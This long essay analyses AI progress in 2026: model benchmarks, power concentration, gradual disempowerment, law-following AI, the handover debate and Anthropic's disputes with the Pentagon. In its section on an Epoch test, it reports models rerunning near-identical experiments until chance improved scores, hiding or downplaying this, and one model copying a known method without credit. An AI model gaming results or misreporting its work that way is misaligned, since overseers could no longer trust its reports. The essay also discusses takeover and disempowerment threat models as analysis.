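In October 2026 the leading AI models were almost level on an index that Epoch AI uses to compare models across many benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. A Google model from early September had scored 157, so a company can close a gap quickly.

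Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. The best, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index. That put it between OpenAI's leading models of March and April, six to seven months behind, though some of these scores come from only a few tests. If the lag stays that short and progress stays at its recent pace, any government with the chips can soon run AI nearly as good as the leader's. At the tenfold pace, the same lag would mean an enormous gap in capability.

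Public scores may also understate the gap. Companies have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. That could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, or that the estimate is unstable. If Anthropic had been improving much faster than its rivals for a year, its public models should be clearly ahead by now, but in October they weren't.

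### A test of invention

A much faster explosion would probably need AI that can invent methods as well as write code. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes an experiment from October 2026 in which Epoch AI tested for this ability. The researchers picked Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique people had recently invented for training a model to teach itself from its previous mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to analyzing the results.

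Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. After similar running times, the figure was 15%, and Sol seemed to have got there by copying older methods. In the full report, which has the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's result at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no real improvement. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left it out.

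Newer models did better, but their training data probably included descriptions of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement the technique after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so a model can struggle to implement a technique even if its training data described it.

This was a single test built around one technique, and it is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can greatly speed up people who supply the ideas and check the results. But it counts against the bottom row of the table. If people still have to think of the promising ideas and catch the inflated claims, they will limit how fast the research can go.

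### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the world suddenly at all. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* they compare it with earlier technologies, which spread through society gradually. Narayanan defends this view in a published conversation, Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can advance. An AI system that books travel or runs part of a business has to learn from unusual cases, and it often meets them only while working inside real organizations. When mistakes are expensive, those organizations will not let it learn by trial and error. As AI takes over some tasks, workers will move to the ones it cannot yet do. He expects companies without AI to become uncompetitive, as companies without the internet are now, but he thinks this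 will take decades. He also doubts that AI could simply be "good at running a company", since success requires an edge over competitors, who can use the same AI.

Cotra replies that the danger can start before the slowest users adopt AI. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to adopt it while its developers use it almost exclusively to build better AI. Outsiders would see little change until the companies deployed a far more capable system in the rest of the economy. Criminals and would-be rulers would also use AI without waiting for regulators.

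The two agree on what evidence would help. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine finding that, inside AI companies, AI systems led teams, made purchasing decisions and moved large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views. Some of that evidence has since appeared. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But writing code under human direction is still far from running a department. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from their organization. The best two scored 65% on average, and none reliably met the organization's standards.

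Narayanan's speed limit is a strong objection to versions of Cotra's scenario in which a company builds weapons in secret, because the company would need factories, materials and field tests, which take time and are hard to hide. It is a weak objection to versions that rely on software attacks, which need far less contact with the physical world. A company also does not have to wait for society to adopt its AI before using it for its own research.

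### A large share of world output

A company could also gain power by becoming extraordinarily rich. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

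Growth at such rates soon leads to absurd totals. If a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $100 billion grew tenfold every year, its revenue would exceed a tenth of today's world output in just over two years. If it grew by a factor of 3.5 each year, this would take just under four years.

Investors do not seem to expect this. A buyer content with a 5% return would pay $1.75 trillion for a steady profit of just under $90 billion a year, and that profit is less than a tenth of one percent of world output. The valuation may include a small chance of far larger profits, but it is far below what a company with a tenth of the world economy would be worth.

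To get that far, a company would have to sell AI that does a large part of the work people are now paid for, including physical work, and customers would have to adopt it within years. It would also need a lasting lead, because as long as several companies and free open-weight models offer something similar, competition holds prices down and customers keep most of the benefit. Suppliers of chips and electricity would want their share, and governments could tax the rest.

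If all this happened, money would buy more power than it does now. Rose Hadshar of Forethought explains why in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A billionaire who wants more done today has to find skilled people willing to do it, but the supply of workers grows slowly and organizations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With capable AI, the billionaire could buy more compute and run more copies of the AI. Hadshar does not think one company has to end up with all the wealth, and a whole industry might get rich together. That would be less extreme than rule by one firm, though elections might still lose much of their importance.

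### Selling every model to outsiders

One safeguard would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra points out that this is hard to arrange precisely and that a closer race leaves developers less time to make their AI safe. She is more interested in legally requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

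A duty to sell would stop a company from keeping far better AI to itself. Governments could use the same model to defend themselves, and outsiders would learn what it can do. Narayanan's view of safety also supports this duty. He thinks societies develop something like an immune system by meeting weak versions of a threat before strong ones, which is possible only if new capabilities reach the public in small steps.

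But buying access to a model does not give the customer the developer's computing power. Wildeford estimates that AI companies use their AI with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. A company that met its duty to sell could still have an AI workforce that no customer could match. The law would also have to control prices, reserve capacity for outsiders and define internal use strictly. At the tenfold pace, a one-month delay between first using a model and first selling access to it would put a company ahead by a factor of 4.5.

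Some buyers will be dangerous. A model that can find flaws in any software would be useful to criminals, and in 2026 developers withheld some models from general sale for such reasons. If the law allowed sales only to vetted buyers, whoever vetted them would decide who gets the most powerful technology.

The duty to sell also partly recreates the close race that Cotra wants to avoid, because rivals could buy the leader's model and use it for their own research. A company three months ahead can spend three months on safety work and still be first, but this would be much harder if its competitors had its best tools. But being first is worth less if everyone can soon buy the result, so companies might have less reason to hurry. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested avoiding the dilemma by not automating AI research, but that would require every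 leading developer to hold back.

### Training AI to obey the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for Cotra's other requirement in *Law-Following AI*. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. People commit crimes with computers, so agents this capable will be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. They conclude that developers should design agents to obey human laws. In an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe defined a law-following AI more precisely as one that complies with a defined set of human rules as if it were a person subject to them, and interprets them as a lawyer would. It complies whether or not the person giving it orders wants it to.

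An AI that refused illegal orders from a company's chief executive would protect the government from that company. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want officials to verify that AI agents will refuse such orders before giving them any government power.

The proposal raises a legal problem because most legal duties fall on persons, and AI systems are not legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI agents could have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a possible model in Spanish law, which already recognizes certain entities without legal personality.

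An AI that obeyed the law would not hack the army or falsify an election. Its obedience would do much less to stop a company that gained its power legally, by outcompeting everyone, lobbying skillfully and declining to sell its best AI. A country's laws also protect its own institutions better than they protect foreigners. AI that followed US law might still help an American company dominate a smaller country whose government had no say in the AI's training. And whoever controls the legislature and the courts could change what the AI considers legal.

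Both of Cotra's requirements need an outside party to check that companies comply. METR's study of Anthropic shows how difficult that can be even when a company cooperates. According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is reasonable, but it means the public cannot judge the size of a company's lead without evidence that might help rivals catch up. An inspector with a legal right to see everything could report privately to a court or a legislative committee, but the public would then have to trust the inspector.

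### Would the government step in first?

A company's data centers stand on a state's territory and depend on that state's electricity grid, and the state's police can arrest the company's executives. In a comment on Cotra's essay, Linch argues that partial or full nationalization is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. For a similar reason, nonplus rated takeovers led by companies less likely than those led by heads of government.

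The objection holds only if officials notice the danger and act while they still can. They are getting some warning. Anthropic told prospective investors in late 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, and Cotra thinks it already has. But three months is a short time for a government to understand secret research, find legal authority and take over a company that will probably sue. Acting in time would be even harder for officials who already depended on the company's AI for intelligence and cyberdefense, especially if they asked that AI for advice.

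The objection is still a good one when the state is powerful and the company is on its own soil. Even at two or three times today's pace, the US government has time to act. If it nationalized the company, the president would control what the best AI is trained to do and who may use it. Linch considers this a danger in itself, and the safeguards against a head of government are weaker than those against a company. Other countries would be no safer, because they cannot nationalize an American company and its AI would now belong to a state that already has an army.

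## Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose power without anyone setting out to take it, whether through a coup or by using a company to overpower its government. They expect companies, governments and audiences to repeatedly choose AI over people because it is cheaper or better. Each choice may be sensible, but together they could leave people with too little influence to change course, even if no AI system ever rebelled.

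### Why institutions have served people

People steer institutions partly on purpose, by voting or by refusing to buy things. Kulveit and colleagues also stress the influence people have because institutions need them. Rulers need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, but companies also have to pay workers and please customers, most of whom earn their money at other companies. Culture depends on people to write songs and sermons and to want to pass them on, so an idea that ruins everyone who believes it usually dies out.

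AI would weaken institutions' dependence on people in the economy, government and culture at the same time. People would lose their wages, and then their say over what companies make as AI took over purchasing and management. A government could collect taxes, draft laws and police the streets with few human employees. AI would also produce most entertainment, news and political argument, and some people would have most of their conversations with it.

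People can lose influence even when they keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real AI use can disempower people, considers teams of people and AI whose output reflects human values less well than purely human work would. If these teams are more efficient, they will outcompete people working without AI, and important work will gradually reflect human values less.

Losses in one area also speed up losses in the others. A delivery company that replaces its drivers with AI can spend some of the savings on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes automation seem normal. The drivers then have less money to give to political campaigns, and their union can no longer stop deliveries. The next company finds it easier to do the same, and a competitor that keeps its drivers out of loyalty may go bankrupt.

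### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government collects $1 trillion a year, $800 billion from taxes on wages and $200 billion from taxes on profits. Over twenty years, AI takes over most jobs. Wage taxes fall to $100 billion, but taxes on profits, nearly all of which now come from AI, rise to $1.9 trillion. The government's revenue has doubled and it could give every citizen a comfortable income, but it has much less to gain from its citizens' work.

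| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by 10% | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Extra revenue if profits rise by 10% | $20 billion | $190 billion |
| Wage taxes lost in a one-month general strike | $67 billion (6.7% of revenue) | $8 billion (0.4% of revenue) |

A finance minister who wanted more revenue would once have funded schools and hospitals, but would now fund power stations and data centers. A general strike now hardly matters, and the table understates this change because strikes used to stop companies' profits as well. The AI companies have gained leverage because taxes on profits supply 95% of revenue and the companies can threaten to move abroad.

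Voters can still demand hospitals, and the government can afford them. But if the government ignores voters, they have little left to withhold. They are also more vulnerable to a single bad decision. In an online debate about the paper, one defender said that a worker who loses his savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state is one whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of such countries to do badly despite their wealth. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, predicts that AI will have a similar effect. Powerful people and organizations would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, and the present distribution of power could become fixed.

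*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments pay for schools, health care and many public jobs, but allow citizens little say in who rules. This is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear than mass poverty is, since it shows that people can be comfortable and powerless at the same time.

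Oil money doesn't reliably destroy democracy. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is one. Venezuela depended on oil throughout its decades as a democracy. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that oil revenue reshapes institutions and that existing institutions affect what a country does with the revenue. Established democracies may therefore cope with AI better than the comparison with oil states suggests.

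But Norway is a mild test, because Norwegians still staff the army and the ministries, and most adults work and pay tax. Oil gives a government another source of money, while AI could also give it another source of labor. The AI version of the curse could therefore be much worse, but only if AI can do nearly everything. One objection from readers of *The Intelligence Curse* is that AI able to run a whole economy would already be dangerous enough to wipe people out, so job replacement is the wrong thing to worry about. The slow scenario requires AI that can replace most people but doesn't seize power in the meantime.

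### Voters, investors and AI advisers

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, relies on voters to prevent disempowerment, since people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but none that counteracts it, as if society would slide toward catastrophe without resisting. People who expect to lose out may organize long before AI can replace them. He calls the resulting upheaval a social singularity, because the expectation of superintelligence could cause it before superintelligence exists.

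Some resistance has already appeared. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports a 2026 survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community. However, 77% were worried about electricity costs, so their opposition is weak evidence that people would resist AI that lowered their bills or shortened their wait for a doctor.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that formal power will continue to bring real power. One of them points out that the British state does many things in the name of a king who has little say in them. A critic replied that kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. By this analogy, AI would first take some countries by force, which is the older fear of AI takeover. The critic is right about the history, but it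 is not very comforting, because kings lost power despite having the law on their side once other people had the money and the soldiers.

Investors might do better than voters. Davidson suggests that people could share in the growth by having AI invest on their behalf, as venture capitalists do now. Defenders of the paper replied in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which partly answers this objection, but people with no savings when wages disappear can't buy any. Investors also need the state to enforce their property rights, and it may have less reason to protect small investors as it comes to need them less.

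Each safeguard therefore depends partly on another. Davidson asks why this dependence wouldn't instead help the economy, the state and culture keep one another healthy, given that they start out in fairly good condition. This may be the most important gap in the argument, because feedback amplifies whichever influence is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues show that AI's influence would be harmful, but not that it would be stronger than the resistance from voters, owners and courts.

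AI advisers could help people see the danger coming. If AI does what its users want, people can ask it where a policy will lead and change course if the answer is bad. Kulveit's side questions whom the AI would serve. An AI system loyal to a ministry might serve the ministry's interests while officials approve whatever it proposes, and one loyal to a president could make him a dictator. Davidson questions why officials wouldn't notice that the ministry's system was doing this and retrain it, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

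Leaders may also ignore a warning because heeding it could mean losing to their rivals. One author imagines leaders accepting a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which AI does as it pleases with what they owned. Those who refuse may lose to those who accept. Leaders could agree among themselves to refuse, but they would have to settle how to divide the gains, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

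### Who ends up with the power

Davidson accepts much of this if AI is misaligned, because competition would make misaligned systems harder to restrain. He also thinks extreme power concentration is plausible. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he finds it "much less convincing" that everyone, including the elite, would lose power if AI is aligned. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagrees. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in August 2025, he argued that people could lose control even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals.

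They partly mean different things by alignment. Kulveit agrees that AI would avoid the problem if it did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but he denies that AI would avoid it by merely doing what its developer wants and approves.

Davidson has the stronger argument about the elite. Someone who owns an AI company and can still give it orders has strong reason to stop before losing everything. But this does not protect people who own no AI, and the owner may be content to let them lose their influence. So if alignment succeeds, the most likely bad outcome is that a small group holds unchecked power without having staged a coup.

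Gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of human influence and the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it. A country that has automated its tax office but could still take the work back depends on AI without being disempowered by it. In practice, it is hard to know when the country has lost that ability, since people forget how to do work they no longer practice.

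*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the assumption by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people well enough today for human pressure to correct them. If they don't, people have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but also weaker means of defending what they have.

### What employment can show

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the labor market is evidence against the view that AI will sideline people. In an October 2026 lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that if people who hold that view had heard about today's AI five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. But AI can take over a great deal of work before mass layoffs follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans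 to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September.

The absence of mass joblessness is good evidence that most workers still have economic leverage, but weaker evidence that they will keep it over the next few years. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that replacement will begin with freezes on entry-level hiring, which might not show up in total employment for some time. People might also keep their jobs while AI makes the decisions. High unemployment would not prove that people had lost political power either, since unemployed people vote and a responsive government might tax AI to support them. Better evidence would be whether officials ever overrule their AI's advice, where governments get their money, and whether strikes still work.

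### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a lecture published in November, attacks the widespread assumption in the AI industry that AI will end up running companies and governments. Ball, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, says people share this assumption because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they all think it is good. Critics call the idea "handoverism". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a big AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, but he preferred it to everyone dying.

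The argument became a public quarrel on November 25. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She cited an earlier interview in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She also noted his view that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

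Rival executives sounded firmer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same phrase Altman had used that month. Amodei distinguished this from letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, about which he had mixed views. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", and Microsoft's AI chief,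 Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him against the slogans. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Outside observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's disavowal of AI handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers it consistent with Amodei's public record, but thinks no company has a workable alternative to handover. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

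Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks offers little protection against a gradual loss of power. A ministry might automate its forecasts one year, its draft laws the next and its decisions about benefits after that. Each is a task, and no one ever proposes to surrender the government. Amodei accepts that some automation may have to slow down or stop, to give people time to adapt to job losses and to keep AI from building its successors too autonomously. Wang's and Altman's statements are no clearer about where to draw the line.

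A few people defend a peaceful loss of human power. One argument is that hardly anyone regrets that the industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy, and that individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse lives afterward. AI systems might likewise have interests that deserve respect. But aristocrats kept their rights as citizens and could compete for power under the new rules, so the comparison supports sharing power with AI more than giving it up permanently.

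### Institutions for a danger with no culprit

Safeguards against coups can stop a particular person from giving a particular order, but the harm from gradual disempowerment comes from the combined effect of many useful products, so somebody first has to measure it. According to Mowshowitz, the research group Apollo Research wants governments to require reports on how much AI companies have automated their own development. Duvenaud has described plans for an index of how much agency people are losing. Neither measure would give anyone much power, but a worrying result would help only if somebody had the authority to act on it.

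*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and calls for legislatures to act before governments lose their reason to care. The money could support people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI revenue, which is the problem in the worked example. The tax would protect people much better if it paid into a citizen-owned fund that no later government could easily take away.

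Law could also reserve certain decisions for people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that such commitments will need legal force to survive competitive pressure. It suggests that aligned AI could represent people in lawmaking they cannot follow themselves, which might reflect their interests better than occasional elections do. But if citizens stop checking what their AI representatives do, whoever trains those representatives gains a great deal of power. A country that keeps slower human decision-making may also lose business to one that doesn't, so such rules would work better if many countries adopted them together.

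*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. It would be harder for a president or a chief executive to capture than an ordinary regulator. But it would have no police or inspectors of its own, so governments would have to enforce its decisions. Governments have the most reason to do so while they still need their citizens' work and taxes. Duvenaud expects that governments would later keep the most capable AI for themselves and deny citizens any system powerful enough to organize an effective protest.

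## Who controls dangerous capabilities: three disputes of 2026

Duvenaud's prediction is about the future, but in 2026 American companies and the US government were already disputing who controls powerful AI. The Department of Defense tried to bar Anthropic from military business because the company would not lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic chose who could have Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and withheld it from everyone else. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their AI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which.

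### Two limits on military use

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking, for example. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill with little or no human control. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California and the source for most of what follows, shows that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

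In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that existing law does not address what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people, and AI could combine them into a detailed file on each person, which no human staff could do.

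On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services permit any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its usage limits. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which conflicted with labeling Anthropic a risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

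The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified them, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

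| Government action | What it covered | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | District court blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | District court blocked it |
| Designation under a 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Anthropic's products in national security systems | District court struck it down |
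| Designation under a 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Claude in the department's information systems, whether the department or a contractor put it there | Appeals court upheld it, 2–1 |

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco suspended the designation under the 2010 law on March 26, and the government appealed, as Anthropic (2026) says in its brief in the other case. On August 27, Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim.

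The 2010 law concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the military has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining complaint was that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by acting from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand.

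The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the designation under the 2018 law, and in April it refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 two of the three judges upheld the designation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), they thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation and rejected the claim of retaliation.

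The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading fits the facts better than the majority's because Anthropic, unlike a saboteur, had openly told the department about its limits and argued over them for months. But the majority also had a practical point, since a tool that fails in battle is dangerous whatever its maker's motives.

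Before the appeals court ruled, the government argued that Lin's decision did not help Anthropic in that court because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The appeals court upheld one designation and Lin struck down the other, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. By late November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court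 to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Congress had less effect than the courts. The 2010 law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees and to decide that no milder measure was reasonably available. He notified the committees by letter but didn't say which milder measures he had considered, and nothing else in the court record shows this. Canceling the contract was an obvious option, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

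### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, five weeks after Hegseth signed the designations, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos model for defensive security work. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and exploit them without human help, and the UK government's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multistage attacks. Anthropic decided that the model was too dangerous for general release and limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the Glasswing partners, which included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase.

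Anthropic planned to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It thought this work might take years but expected AI to advance substantially within months. It chose the partners by its own criteria, and there was no agreed public standard for who should qualify. A large American bank could use Mythos to search its systems for flaws while other banks waited.

The US government also got access. Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting outsiders use the model, and Amodei discussed it with the White House on April 17. News reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency (NSA) was deploying Mythos at about that time. The NSA, which collects foreign intelligence and protects government communications, is part of the Department of Defense, whose memorandum had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" a month earlier.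 Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that it did not really fear sabotage.

Glasswing found flaws much faster than anyone repaired them. On Anthropic's public list, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is about 4% fixed in seven months, and at that rate the rest would take another 13 years. This estimate may be too high, since the list may lag behind the repairs and maintainers probably start with the most serious flaws. Still, giving a few companies a powerful tool for finding flaws does little for safety if maintainers cannot keep up.

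They had little time, since by October the best open-weight model trailed OpenAI's by only six to seven months on cybersecurity tests, according to Mantell and Stewart's figures. That comparison did not include Mythos, so the lag behind Mythos may have been longer. But it suggests that a company can keep such an ability to itself for months, not years, before anyone can download something close to it.

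By November, Anthropic had moved from choosing partners to selling two versions of one model, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while cybersecurity and biomedical organizations could apply for Mythos. More people can now use the underlying model, but Anthropic still decides who gets it without those safeguards.

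### The weaknesses in cryptography

Much of the encryption used online depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but finding the two primes from their product could take longer than anyone can wait. Anyone who found a good enough shortcut could read private messages or forge digital signatures. A broken method can't be repaired like a faulty program, because the weakness is in the mathematics, so every bank, hospital and government that relies on it has to switch to another.

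In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses or say exactly when. They had told the government first and consulted it about what to make public.

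Outsiders therefore had trouble judging the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two government notices from December 2. In one, three federal bodies including the NSA reported discoveries by "American SI companies" but found no immediate and widespread threat. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", though no company has built superintelligence in the sense used here. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a "significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive information. These assessments may both be true if the attacks are still hard to carry out, but the public had no way to check. Britain's cybersecurity agency provided some outside confirmation, calling the discovery new and valid after a US briefing, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

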